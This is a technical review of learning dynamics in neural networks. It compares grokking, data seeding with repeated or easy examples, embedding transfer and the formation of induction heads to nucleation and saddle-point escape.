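When grokking occurs without sampling noise, its onset does not follow a random waiting time. A run that uses every example at each step should repeat itself, apart from rounding errors, if the starting weights and training pairs are the same. The onsets between steps 6,500 and 21,000 thus come from different starting weights, not from chance during training. Ersoy and Wiesner offer their noise-driven escape in linear networks as an explanation of grokking, but these runs lack the noise it requires.

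With small batches, the question is still open. Power and colleagues found that noise helps networks generalise, but they did not measure whether the wait before generalisation depends exponentially on the noise. In Kataria's fit to 384 network configurations, cited by Opus and Lu, halving the learning rate multiplies the wait by only about 1.4. Escape over a high barrier would lengthen it far more. Nobody seems to have repeated such runs from the same starting weights and measured how the waits are distributed.

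The evidence on hysteresis is incomplete. A network that has learned addition from the whole table keeps the ability with fewer examples than a new network needs to acquire it in a normal run. The gap shrinks with longer training. New networks needed between 25 and 30% of the pairs in runs of 40,000 epochs, but some generalised from 12 to 16% in runs of millions. Varma and colleagues expect that even longer training would let more of them generalise. The gap therefore looks more like a lag in a slow system than a barrier, but the two experiments differ in other ways. Nobody has reported the experiment that would settle the question, which is to slowly lower and raise the number of examples during training.

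Networks generalise quickly when trained on much of the table, after a long delay when trained on less, and not at all below a critical training set size. This is roughly consistent with a small data seed mattering only in a limited range of conditions. But experiments that vary the whole training fraction cannot show whether a small seed has the most effect at intermediate fractions.

It also cannot reveal a critical size for a data seed. The response to adding or removing 144 entries was smooth, which looks like the effect of a change in driving force. In an experiment also cited by Opus and Lu, Lin strengthened weight decay in short pulses during the plateau. Larger pulses shifted the time of generalisation further, so the response was graded, although the experiment changed the training method and not the data.

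Experiments have only partly tested whether an ability keeps growing after the seed is withdrawn. Ungrokking experiments remove training examples after a network has generalised, and the ability survives if enough examples remain. Nobody seems to have removed examples while the circuit was still forming. An experimenter could train networks on 40% of the pairs, stop each at a different value of the restricted loss, and continue training on 25%. None of the 16 networks that Opus and Lu trained from scratch on 25% generalised within 40,000 epochs. If a critical size exists, circuits below some strength should fade and stronger ones should keep growing. If the network is instead at a saddle, even a weak circuit would grow, but it would take longer.

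## Arithmetic learned from a few repeated examples

Changing the training fraction adds or removes thousands of examples at once. An experiment in *Emergent Properties with Repeated Examples* (Charton and Kempe, October 2024) comes closer to seeding, because it keeps the length of training fixed and changes only how often some examples are repeated. Charton and Kempe trained transformers to multiply two integers between 1 and 1,000,000 modulo 67. About 10¹² such pairs exist, so training never has to repeat one.

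Each network had 35 million weights and trained on 600 million examples. When nearly every example was new, none of 30 networks learned the task. They answered 0 every time, which is correct for about 3% of pairs. Another 19 networks still failed after two billion examples.

Charton and Kempe then picked a random group of examples and showed it repeatedly among the new ones, a method they call two-set training. With 2.5 million examples shown 60 times each among 450 million new ones, average accuracy reached 68%. With 25 million shown 18 times each among 150 million new ones, it reached 92%.

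Few individual networks score near these averages, because accuracy on this task rises in sudden steps. The last two plateaus are at about 51% and 99%, so an average of 68% mixes networks that have taken different numbers of steps. The averages also seem to come from only six networks per setting. In a larger set of 26 networks per setting, 15 reached 99% with the smaller repeated group and 14 with the larger one, which is no real difference.

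All 15 networks that trained only on repeated examples from a fixed set of 1, 5 or 10 million memorised their set and failed on other pairs.

### How small is the repeated group?

The 2.5 million repeated examples make up about 0.6% of the distinct examples in the run, but a quarter of all training examples when repeats are counted. The network also keeps training on them until the end, whereas a chemist adds a seed crystal once. Two-set training might therefore be more like changing the solution than adding a seed.

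The results for other group sizes support this. If a share p of the training examples comes from a repeated group of S, the chance that two randomly drawn examples are the same one is about p²/S. An ordinary dataset of S/p² examples would have the same chance, so this number is an effective dataset size. Charton and Kempe don't use this formula, but it puts their results in order:

| Repeated group | Share of training | Times each example appears | Effective size | Networks above 50% accuracy |
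|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 10% | 120 | 50 million | 25 of 26 |
| 1 million | 10% | 60 | 100 million | 0 of 26 |
| 2.5 million | 25% | 60 | 40 million | 24 of 26 |
| 5 million | 25% | 30 | 80 million | 5 of 26 |
| 10 million | 50% | 30 | 40 million | 23 of 26 |
| 25 million | 75% | 18 | 44 million | 20 of 26 |
| 50 million, no new examples | 100% | 12 | 50 million | 22 of 25 |
| 100 million, no new examples | 100% | 6 | 100 million | 0 of 30 |

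Most networks learned when the effective size was 40 to 50 million, few did at 80 million, and none did at 100 million. The group of one million gives a further check. It failed when the other examples were new, but it worked for 22 of 26 networks when they came from a fixed stock of 99 million. Those examples were also repeated five or six times each, which lowers the effective size to about 55 million.

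The threshold here is an upper limit on the size of the repeated group, unlike the critical size that a seed crystal must exceed to grow. At a 10% share, networks succeeded with a group of 0.5 million examples but failed with 1 million. The threshold also depends on how long training runs. Of 19 networks trained on a fixed set of 100 million examples, five had fully learned the task after two billion training examples.

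### Random examples and mixed batches

A seed crystal works because its structure matches that of the new crystal. Charton and Kempe tested whether the choice of repeated examples matters in a similar way, but only on a different task, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. They counted how many of the divisors from 1 to 100 a network predicted correctly. Networks trained the ordinary way on a stock of 100 million pairs got 27 right on average. The average rose to 69 when 50,000 random pairs made up a quarter of the training examples and appeared 3,000 times each.

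The choice of repeated examples seems to matter little, as long as some are repeated. Groups chosen for small numbers, easy divisors or rare large divisors scored between 54 and 67 in the same setting. Replacing the repeated group with a new one after every 25 to 100 appearances also made little difference.

One chosen group, which Charton and Kempe discuss only briefly, is an exception. It contained more small numbers and more large divisors than a random group. With 500,000 repeated pairs, it scored 73, compared with 59 for random ones. The fastest network trained with it reached 60 divisors after 88 million examples, while the fastest with random pairs needed 373 million. The comparison slightly favours the chosen group because it takes the best of 20 networks against the best of 12, but that probably doesn't explain a fourfold difference. Choosing the examples may therefore speed up learning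 more than it raises the final score.

In these experiments, the repeated and new examples also had to share batches. When each batch of 64 contained only one kind, the networks never predicted more than 15 divisors, and none learned multiplication. This requirement only loosely resembles a seed crystal's need to touch the surrounding liquid, because examples in separate batches still change the same weights. Later experiments also succeeded without any mixing.

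### Why repetition can help

In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit in parity, modular addition and two regression tasks. In one parity task, only 6 of 20 inputs affected the answer. A network trained on 16,384 random examples solved it in 1,500 steps, while one trained on all 1,048,576 possible examples needed more than 2,000 steps, each of which took 64 times as much computation. Both networks used their whole dataset at every step, so the difference did not come from sampling noise.

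They also trained networks first on a small set and then on a large one. This worked even though the first phase contained only repeated examples, so mixed batches are not a general requirement. The reason separate batches failed for Charton and Kempe remains unexplained.

The first phase helped even when its labels were random. Such a data seed contains no information about the task, so it is not much like a seed crystal, which needs a suitable structure.

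Liu and colleagues trace the advantage of small datasets to chance correlations. A random sample of N examples always contains some accidental relation between inputs and labels, with a typical size of 1/√N. Fitting this relation enlarges the network's output-layer weights. The input layer learns at a rate proportional to those weights, so it then learns the real rule faster, which is an example of growth from a saddle. As the explanation predicts, the advantage shrank or disappeared when they tuned the starting weights or gave each layer its own learning rate.

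In two-set training, the chance correlations from the repeated group have a typical size of p/√S, which may be why S/p² orders the results on multiplication so well. But this explanation is incomplete, because it doesn't account for why the method fails when the two kinds of example are in separate batches. Separating them leaves their average effect on the weights almost unchanged.

For the simplest parity, the product of two out of d inputs, Liu and colleagues proved that a first phase of training on N examples lets a small model learn in about (Nd)^(1/4) steps, apart from logarithmic factors, when N is between d and d². Making N a hundred times smaller cuts this upper bound to about a third. The bound changes smoothly with N, with no critical size. Their upper bound for training on all examples from the start is higher in wide networks, but they say in a footnote that it can probably be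 lowered, so the proof does not show that skipping the first phase is slower.

Repetition can also help a transformer learn which tokens to attend to. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, analysed a task in which only the last of T tokens determines the answer. At first, the network spreads its attention evenly, so the relevant token contributes only 1/T of the signal. The weights that turn this token into an answer therefore learn slowly, and attention can't improve until they have learned something. After that, the weights and the attention speed up each other's learning, and the loss drops suddenly. The loss falls slightly from the first step, so the plateau before the drop involves no barrier.

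If the relevant token is one particular token in a share p of the sequences, and each token consists of d numbers, the length of the plateau is proportional to

T√d / √(p²d + (1 − p)²)

The network learns the right answer for the repeated token first. This draws attention to the right position, which then helps with every other token because all tokens share the same attention. In seeded compressed sensing, by contrast, the solution spread between neighbouring blocks. For d = 256, repeating the token in a quarter of the sequences makes the plateau about four times shorter, while repeating it in 1% shortens it by only 0.3%. A very small data seed does almost nothing, but its effect grows gradually with p², where p is the fraction of sequences that contain the repeated token, and there is no critical size at which it jumps.

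In larger experiments, Zucchet and colleagues trained transformers to recall which value followed a given key earlier in the sequence. Repetition within a sequence made this ability appear up to four times sooner, and repeating the same tokens across sequences made it appear up to twice as soon. With too much repetition, the networks learned shortcuts, such as choosing the most frequent value. The researchers' theory also predicts that varied data are better for completing the transition, although repetition starts it sooner.

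### Simpler inputs first

Random repetition speeds up learning without giving the network any information about the rule, but in parity, a few well-chosen examples can show the rule directly. Suppose each of d inputs is +1 or −1 and the answer is the product of k of them. With random inputs, no single input is correlated with the answer. But if only one input is −1, the answer is −1 when that input is one of the k and +1 when it isn't. Sparse inputs, which are mostly +1, therefore reveal which positions matter.

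Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, compared two ways of training on a dataset in which a small share ρ of the examples is sparse. A curriculum shows the sparse examples first and then the whole dataset, whereas standard training shows everything in random order. Their theorem covers parities of a fixed number (at least six) of the d input bits. If ρ is about 1/d⁴, the curriculum needs a number of steps roughly proportional to d, while standard training needs at least about d² steps for any fully connected network of similar size. With 100 input bits, that means about 100 steps with the curriculum and at least 10,000 without it, ignoring constants and logarithms.

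The sparse inputs are present in both cases, so the theorem isolates the effect of their order. In a random batch, the many other inputs outweigh the few sparse ones. The theorem's conditions are far from practice, though. The proof adds noise to every gradient and trains the two layers one after the other. To rule out learning without the curriculum, it also needs batches of at least about 1/ρ² examples, which would be 10¹⁶ for 100 inputs.

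Experiments under ordinary conditions agree qualitatively with the theorem. Abbe and colleagues trained a network with four hidden layers on parities of five out of 100 inputs, using batches of 64. With the curriculum, the number of training steps did not depend on ρ, but standard training took more steps as ρ fell. The curriculum was harmful when half of the inputs were sparse. When 1% were sparse, 100,000 examples were enough for the network to learn every parity they tried with the curriculum, including longer ones, while standard training needed more examples as the parities grew longer.

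The sparse inputs tilt a nearly flat part of the loss landscape, so they act more like a temporary increase in driving force than like a piece of the new state. By the time ordinary data replaces them, the network already relies on the right inputs. Abbe and colleagues ran the first phase until training converged, so their experiments don't show how early it could end. Stopping it at different points would directly test for a critical size.

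Easy examples can also work as part of a constant mixture. *Making Hard Problems Easier: A Case Study in Modular Arithmetic* (2024) reports that networks learning to sum many numbers modulo q learned nothing from ordinary random sums alone. Adding sums in which most terms were zero let them learn short sums first and longer ones later. Too many easy sums lowered the final accuracy, and a fixed mixture gave more consistent results than a curriculum.

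The order of training examples alone can also prevent stable learning. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) describes transformers trained on the same 300,000 pairs in different orders, covering about 0.3% of the addition table modulo 9,973. Sorting the pairs by their answers kept the network from learning stably.

### Wrong answers in the training data

Corrupting some of the labels can also prevent a transition, but grokking is surprisingly resistant to it. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer networks on half of the addition table modulo 97, with 35% of the training answers (about 1,650) replaced by random ones. The networks still answered nearly all unseen pairs correctly. Without weight decay, they also memorised the wrong answers, but with enough weight decay they gave the correct answers even for the mislabelled pairs.

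The rule and the memorised errors were stored in different hidden units. The units that carried the rule had periodic weights, as in the circuit Nanda and colleagues found. When Doshi and colleagues removed units one at a time, starting with the least periodic, the network stopped reproducing the memorised errors but still applied the rule. Removing the most periodic units first had the opposite effect.

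The networks failed to generalise only when very many labels were wrong or the training set was very small. With larger training sets, they could generalise despite more label corruption, which Doshi and colleagues attribute to the larger number of correct examples. In nucleation terms, wrong labels reduce the driving force because the arithmetic rule no longer fits all the training data.

The limit depends on the network and its training. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports that in another type of network, accuracy on unseen pairs fell from above 99.9% when no labels were wrong to below 1% when 30% were wrong. Here, too, accuracy changed suddenly while the circuit changed gradually. The units became only gradually less periodic over the same range, and the most periodic ones still had the right relation between their waves.

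A weaker driving force should also delay the transition, but these results are poor evidence for that because Doshi and colleagues mapped which networks had generalised after 2,000 steps, and a network that would have generalised later counts as a failure. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), however, finds that randomly corrupted examples make the loss on modular addition fall faster at first. This is consistent with the benefit Liu and colleagues found from random labels, though a faster early fall in loss does not necessarily make generalisation happen sooner.

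### An embedding from a smaller network

The intervention most like a seed crystal transfers weights instead of data. Before a network can add two symbols, it has to represent each one as a list of numbers, called an embedding. *Let Me Grok for You* (Xu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) first reports tests of several fixed embeddings on addition modulo 113, with 25% of the pairs used for training. Arbitrary symbols and embeddings from a general language model led to grokking. With binary digits, test accuracy improved steadily. With waves like those in the finished circuit, the network memorised and generalised at the same time. The embedding has to suit the task, since binary digits did not remove the delay before generalisation for multiplication.

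Xu and colleagues then used a small network to learn the embedding. They trained it until it performed reasonably well on unseen pairs, copied its embedding into a larger network and trained that network on the same task. An eight-layer transformer started this way showed little delay, even though the small network had reached only 30% test accuracy. Training both networks took 74 seconds, compared with 393 seconds for training the large one from scratch.

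Most recent methods for making grokking happen sooner change the training procedure rather than the examples. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) modifies the training steps, and *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) compares three other such methods, including GrokFast, which amplifies selected parts of the gradient. In a two-layer transformer tested by Xu and colleagues, test accuracy reached 95% later than training accuracy did, by 1,119 epochs with GrokFast and 46 with the copied embedding.

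A large network can complete a structure that was copied only in part. In a simpler task with four features, a network with three hidden units can't exceed 75% accuracy, and in practice it learned three of the features. Xu and colleagues proved that a large network given the small network's embedding can classify almost all unseen examples correctly after a single training step.

They also copied embeddings from eight points in the small network's training. The better the small network performed when its embeddings were copied, the better the large one did, but the delay nearly disappeared only if the small network had already grokked. Eight points are too few to tell whether the benefit rises gradually or begins at a critical strength. Even if it begins at a critical strength, the small network must first make the transition by itself, so this method moves most of the wait to a network that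 takes less compute to train.

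## How induction heads form

Researchers have mostly studied grokking in small networks on artificial tasks, but induction heads form in language models trained on ordinary text. They appear early in training, and their mechanism is simple enough to follow one token at a time.

### Two heads in sequence

Take the tokens "Mira Okoro called Jon. Mira". A network that has never encountered this name can still predict that "Okoro" comes next, with two attention heads in different layers:

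1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and writes down what it was. The position of "Okoro" now also holds the information that "Mira" came before.
2. In the later layer, the induction head attends from the second "Mira" to the position that holds "Mira" as its previous token, which is the position of "Okoro".
3. The induction head copies "Okoro" to the current position and so makes it the likelier next token.

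Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the task needs two layers because "Okoro" and the second "Mira" share no information until the first head has linked them.

The usual order parameter for this circuit is the prefix-matching score. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, compute it by giving the network n random tokens followed by the same n tokens again, with n usually 50. For each head, the score is

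PS = (1/n) Σ a(i, i − n + 1), summed over i = n + 1, …, 2n

where a(i, j) is the share of its attention that the head directs from position i to position j. Token 51 repeats token 1, for example, so the score counts its attention to token 2. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.014, and a perfect induction head scores 1. Random tokens ensure that memorised phrases can't help.

The score measures where a head attends, not whether the network predicts the right token. In one of the networks Aoyama and colleagues trained, accuracy on the repeated tokens rose slightly later than the score. Accuracy counts only the top-ranked token, so the right token can climb from last to second among 50,257 candidates without changing it.

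In 2022, Olsson and colleagues linked the formation of induction heads to a bump in the loss curve and suddenly better in-context learning, the ability to use examples or patterns in the prompt without changing the weights. They argued that these heads are the main source of this ability. Yin and Steinhardt, cited by Aoyama and colleagues, later attributed learning from a few worked examples to a different set of heads. The prefix-matching score is therefore a good order parameter for copying but a less certain one for in-context learning as a whole.

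### Three quantities that grow in order

Muşat and colleagues worked out how the circuit forms in a simplified two-layer transformer. The network reads a list of N items, each followed by its label, then reads one of the items again and has to give its label. If each item is a list of D numbers, the network has 28D² weights. They proved that 19 numbers describe all these weights throughout training, however large D is. The proof assumes that the weights start at zero, that every step uses the gradient averaged over all possible data, and that the data look the same after any rotation. The average gradient then has no preferred direction, so it can change the weights only in a few regular patterns.

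Only three of the 19 numbers became large, one for each part of the circuit. When Muşat and colleagues fixed the other 16 at zero, the induction head formed slightly sooner.

The three parts of the circuit form in the reverse of the order in which it uses them. Before training, attention returns an average of everything in the list, which contains a faint trace of the right label. The output layer learns to use this trace in a time proportional to N. The second layer can then learn to match the item, because each label's position already holds a trace of the item before it. This trace is weaker than the first, so the learning time grows as N². Once both parts are in place, the previous-token head has a strong gradient and forms quickly.

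This proof assumes that training follows the gradient continuously and without noise, so the loss can never rise. The long plateau and sudden drop in loss therefore occur without the network crossing a barrier. Each part makes the next one more useful, as in growth from a saddle point.

The N² law also suggests that a network should learn from lists of ten pairs about a hundred times faster than from lists of a hundred. Seeding a dataset of long lists with short ones might therefore shorten the plateau, and nothing in the equations implies a critical seed size. Muşat and colleagues did not test such mixtures.

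### Predicting the onset in language models

Aoyama and colleagues looked for a formula that predicts the onset from the training settings alone. They trained small language models on up to a billion tokens of web text, each with a different batch size B or context size C, the number of tokens in each training sequence. They fitted three straight lines to each curve of the prefix-matching score and took the first bend as the onset. Together with six published models from the Pythia family, this gave 35 models with up to 6.9 billion weights. The number of training steps before the onset was roughly

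U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 C^0.62)

| Batch size | Context size | Predicted steps | Predicted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 128 | 10,200 | 21 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 410 million |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | 390 | 820 million |

Model size made no significant difference. The correlation between predicted and observed token counts was 0.986, but it was this high partly because both counts include the tokens per step. On models left out of the fit, which are a better test, the formula usually explained 80 to 90% of the variation.

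The effect of batch size is evidence against a barrier that the network crosses by chance. Larger batches reduce noise, so the Kramers–Arrhenius law would make the wait exponentially longer, but the formula gives 780 steps with batches of 512 and 2,800 with batches of 16, at the same learning rate. The onset also varied little when Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of the settings with three initialisation seeds each. Three runs per setting are too few to establish a distribution, but chance escapes should have produced a noticeably wide spread even so.

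In language modelling, induction heads start to form after fewer training steps when contexts are longer, whereas Muşat and colleagues found that longer lists delay their formation. Every token in language modelling is a training example, so a longer context provides more examples per training step and more repetitions to copy. In the list task, only the final answer counts, and a longer list just makes the right label harder to find.

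An earlier onset does not always give a better model. With 1,024-token contexts and a fixed amount of text, a batch size of 64 gave the lowest final loss on unseen text, even though larger batches led to an earlier onset.

### Repetition that can be relied on

Whether induction heads form at all depends on the text. Aoyama and colleagues describe it with two numbers. Frequency is how often a token repeats an earlier one, as the second "Mira" does. Reliability is how often the same token then follows again, as "Okoro" would. They generated artificial text from the statistics of word pairs on the web, set both numbers in the second half of each sequence, and trained 60 networks. In their fit, the best head's score reaches one half when

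reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

If one token in ten repeats an earlier one, the next token has to repeat about 37% of the time. If only one in a hundred does, the next token has to repeat 89% of the time.

Reliability matters more than the total amount of repetition. Text with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3 contains as many repeated pairs as text with the two values swapped, but induction heads formed only in the first. Copying is right 30% of the time in the first text and 10% in the second, so reliability resembles a driving force. The change from failure to success is fairly gradual, with the fitted final score rising from 0.1 to 0.9 as reliability increases by a factor of about 2.3. Training stopped after a fixed amount of text, so a network that hadn't formed the head by then might still form it with more training.

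In natural text, the share of passages with a repeated pair affected how steeply the score rose. Its effect on when the rise began was not statistically significant, but the correlation was −0.64 across only a few datasets, so more repetition may well make the rise start earlier. No induction head formed when only 30% of passages contained a repeated pair. Other experiments change the data during training or remove the repeated patterns completely.

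Repetition alone is not enough to form induction heads. Aoyama and colleagues also generated text in which each token was independent of the one before it, apart from the imposed repetitions. By the prefix-matching score, no head formed even when frequency and reliability were both 0.9, though other measures showed partial copying. Near the boundary, heads formed only when the tokens also fell into categories and a few tokens were much more common than the rest, as in natural language.

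### A discontinuity in the amount of data

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest case for a first-order transition in this circuit. It covers only the circuit's first half, the previous-token head, called a copy head in the paper. A network with one attention layer receives random tokens and must output the previous token at each position.

Researchers calculated which attention pattern is most probable after training on P sequences, using the same Bayesian reasoning as singular learning theory. Most transformers use softmax attention, which converts raw scores into positive shares that add up to one. If the previous token gets R times the share of every other token, the penalty for larger weights grows as (ln R)², while the benefit of a better fit grows with P. Near the transition, as R increases, the penalty first grows faster than the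 benefit, then more slowly, then faster again once the fit can hardly improve. The penalty minus the benefit therefore has two minima, one with nearly even attention and one with copying.

With sequences of 25 tokens and a vocabulary of five, the copying valley becomes the deeper one at about 300 training sequences. As predicted, the trained networks' loss dropped abruptly at that point. Networks with linear attention, which uses the raw scores directly, changed continuously. They first learned, from far fewer examples, to attend evenly to the whole sequence, then gradually shifted their attention towards the previous token.

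The number 300 is the size of the dataset, not a point in training. Each point on the curve comes from separate networks trained repeatedly on their own P sequences until they stopped improving. Like singular learning theory, the calculation gives the best solution for a given dataset, not how long a network takes to reach it. A language model reads more than 300 sequences in its first few steps, long before any induction head forms.

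The experiments also show that a discontinuity in the best solution does not necessarily trap a network at a higher loss. Lavie and colleagues trained ten networks for each dataset size, and every network with softmax attention reached the lower-loss solution. Some networks with linear attention got stuck at a higher loss, even though their transition is continuous, and the researchers excluded those networks from the main results.

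The formula of Aoyama and colleagues predicts the onset of copying in transformers with softmax attention without using any early signal, and the theory of Lavie and colleagues predicts the critical dataset size. Lavie and colleagues' conclusion that the onset in softmax attention comes without warning and is intrinsically unpredictable from earlier observations is therefore too strong for language models.

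### Specialised heads and the size of the dataset

In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) tested how dataset size affects BERT-Small, a language model that fills in missing words. They trained it separately on fixed sets of 1,000 to 60,000 sequences, with five initialisation seeds for each size. They looked for syntactic heads, which attend from a word to the word it depends on grammatically, such as from an article to its noun.

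The best head's accuracy on these grammatical links rose sharply over a limited range of dataset sizes. On large datasets, it also jumped during training as the loss dropped, but on small ones the network overfitted early and accuracy never jumped. A network can therefore lack a specialised head because it has too little data, in which case training longer on the same data won't help.

To explain this, Catteau and colleagues solved a simpler model in which several heads have to find the one informative token in a sequence. The heads specialise at specific dataset sizes and learn strong features before weak ones. These transitions are continuous even though the model uses softmax attention, so softmax alone does not make a transition first-order, and the task also matters.

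Their model also connects dataset size with training time. Before the heads specialise, the network sits at a saddle, where the loss curves downwards with strength C in the direction of the strongest feature. With a strong penalty λ on the weights, the number of sequences required is about

N = λD/C

where D is the number of values that represent a token. In training without a penalty, on fresh data and from very small weights of size η, the onset comes after a time of about

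t = ln(√D/η)/C

Doubling C halves the data and the time required, so examples that strengthen the feature should reduce both. The time formula contains the same logarithm as the delay at the saddle of a linear network, and again there is no barrier.

Catteau and colleagues are cautious about extending this to BERT, since experiments on a finite network can't prove a true phase transition. They also evaluated each network at its lowest loss on unseen text, which makes the critical dataset size depend on the learning rate. Other abilities may appear suddenly only because of how training proceeds, with no threshold in the amount of data. Their BERT experiments don't measure induction heads, so the evidence for those is indirect.

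### Separate changes in larger models

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, examined saved checkpoints of three larger models and found at least two changes in how attention was organised, far apart in training. The bump that Olsson and colleagues described can suggest a single change. Two of the models, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, have about a billion weights each. The third, OLMoE, has seven billion but uses only about one billion for each token. Xu counted an induction head as formed when it directed at least 50 times as much attention to the right token as to the average other token.

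Xu compared these heads with attention sinks, which are heads that attend mostly to the first token, whatever it is.

| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total training, in tokens | 300 billion | 3,048 billion | 5,117 billion |
| First sampled checkpoint with three induction heads | 6 billion | 23 billion | 20 billion |
| First sampled checkpoint with sinks in half of all heads | 300 billion | 264 billion | 419 billion |

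The times for induction heads are upper limits, because Xu sampled few checkpoints. OLMoE already had the heads at its first published checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens. In Pythia, no head met the criterion at 1.1 billion tokens, but an additional check at about 2 billion found one that scored more than twice the required value. Aoyama and colleagues' formula puts the first bend for Pythia at about 0.8 billion tokens. This is consistent with the checkpoint results but is not an independent test, since they included Pythia in their fit.

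Sinks spread gradually in Pythia and OLMoE. In OLMo, they rose from 7% of heads at 117 billion tokens to 70% at 264 billion, which Xu calls a sharp phase transition. But these are neighbouring checkpoints, and the interval between them is longer than all the training before it, so they can't show whether the change was sudden. Xu attributes the differences in how sinks spread to both training data and architecture. With only one training run per model, the comparison can't firmly separate the effects of data, architecture and chance.

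The ability to copy also outlasts the heads that first provide it. Of the heads in the first or final induction circuit, only about a third were in both. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads later lost the induction pattern almost completely. One of them began attending instead to the earlier copy of the current token, the first "Mira" in the example above. Removing that head from the finished model still lowered accuracy on a copying test by about three percentage points, out of a total of only 4 to 5%. An experimenter who tracks a single head could therefore conclude that a network has lost an ability it still has, so the order parameter should cover all heads.

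## Adding and removing the data behind induction heads

Aoyama and colleagues found that models trained on artificial text with too little reliable repetition formed no induction heads. Other researchers have removed repetition from real text, given it more weight or added more of it, and then retrained language models. Some of these changes prevented the heads from forming and others only delayed them.

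### From a change in the network to a change in the data

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tried to calculate which change in the training data would produce a chosen change inside a network. They started from susceptibility, which is how much a measured internal property would change if the data distribution shifted slightly. Physicists use the same word for how strongly a material's magnetisation responds to a weak magnetic field.

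The internal property describes a single attention head. The quantity φ is the increase in loss when the head's weights change randomly and all other weights stay frozen. The average of φ over likely settings of the head's weights is the single-head counterpart of a whole network's local learning coefficient.

Now let one particular token, in its context, make up an extra share ε of the data. The average loss L becomes L + ε(ℓ − L), where ℓ is the loss on that token. In the Bayesian account of singular learning theory, each setting of the weights has a probability proportional to exp(−nβL), where n is the number of examples and β is a constant. The shift multiplies this probability by exp(−nβε(ℓ − L)), so settings that predict the token worse than the average token become less likely. If φ also tends to be high at those settings, its average falls. Apart from the constant factor nβ, the rate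 of change is

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

The covariance is positive when the two quantities tend to be high together. Researchers can estimate it from one trained network, without retraining, by sampling many weight settings close to the trained ones. In *Structural Inference* (2025), Baker, Wang and colleagues applied this method to about 164,000 tokens.

The network that Wang and Murfet studied has 16 attention heads, so each token has 16 susceptibilities. These fill a table χ with one row for each head and one column for each token. If dh lists small changes in how much each token counts in training, and dμ lists the resulting changes in the average φ of each head, then

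dμ = χ dh

To find the data for a desired change in the heads, they solve the equation in the other direction:

dh = χ† dμ

There are far more tokens than heads, so many different changes in the data would have the same effect. The pseudo-inverse χ† gives the change with the smallest sum of squares. Suppose there is one head and two tokens, with susceptibilities of 3 and 1, and the target is a rise of 1. Raising the first token by 1/3 or the second by 1 would achieve this. The pseudo-inverse instead raises the first by 0.3 and the second by 0.1, in proportion to their susceptibilities.

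The table also splits into pairs of patterns, each linking a pattern of tokens to a pattern of heads. In the second-strongest pair, the tokens that stand out complete a sequence from earlier in the text, as "Okoro" does after the second "Mira", and the heads that stand out belong to the induction circuit. This pair accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the table, compared with 96% for the strongest. Its match with induction is imperfect, because the token pattern also contrasts repeated sequences with word endings. Under the equation, the way to strengthen or weaken the circuit is to change each token's weight in proportion to its score on this pattern.

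### Repetition with a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4

Wang and Murfet tested the rule on a language model with two layers and 3 million weights. They multiplied the loss on tokens with a score below −2, the clearest cases of repetition, by 0, 1, 2 or 4. Tokens with a score above 0 kept a factor of 1. Between these scores the factor changed linearly, so a token with a score of −1 had a factor of 2.5 in the runs that multiplied the clearest cases by 4. They trained four networks with each multiplier for up to about 20,000 steps, well past when induction heads normally form.

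With a factor of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With factors of 2 and 4, they formed sooner and reached higher prefix-matching scores, and the previous-token heads in the first layer changed in a similar way. Networks with normal weighting usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a factor of 4 often had three.

The changes had side effects. When one network was compared for each factor, the network with normal weighting had the lowest loss on ordinary text. A factor of 0 also changed how the heads responded to word parts, numbers and opening brackets.

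The equation is exact only for very small shifts, and factors of 0 and 4 are large shifts, so the experiment supports the direction of change the equation gives but not its size. It also doesn't show whether the network crosses a barrier or leaves a saddle. Onset times at several factors between 1 and 4 could help distinguish the two.

### A third of all tokens

Wang and Murfet do not report what share of the tokens they re-weighted, but Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, provide a rough guide. They ignored the loss on every token that completes a pair already present in the same context. Those tokens stayed in the text, but predicting them no longer lowered the loss. In the Pile, a large text collection that both groups used, this rule applied to 31.7% of tokens.

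The share in the smaller experiment may differ. Its 5,000-token vocabulary makes repeated pairs more common, but its shorter contexts contain fewer of them, and its weighting follows a score instead of a yes-or-no rule. If repetition made up about 32% of the total, a factor of 4 raised that to about 65%. That is too large a change to call a data seed, and it affects the driving force throughout the text, like concentrating or diluting a whole solution.

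Şahin and colleagues trained models with a billion weights and included a control that Wang and Murfet lacked, a model trained while ignoring the same number of tokens chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model correctly continued repeated random sequences 93.7% of the time, the control 93.5%, and the model without a reward for repetition only 13.3%. The effect therefore depends on which tokens are ignored, not how many.

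During training, 12 of the 128 heads in the ordinary model reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8. Only one head did so in the model without the reward, and its score rose gradually over 1,800 steps. Six of that model's ten highest-scoring heads made the right token less likely, so a high score did not always mean that a head was copying.

Prefix matching may survive because previous-token heads are useful for other purposes, such as joining pieces of words. To test whether these heads are enough to produce prefix matching, Şahin and colleagues took the output of a layer containing them from a partly trained model and fed it into the later layers of the same model as they were before training. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the heads that responded most were among the strongest in the finished model. A random network thus contains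 weak tendencies that training can amplify, as in growth from a saddle.

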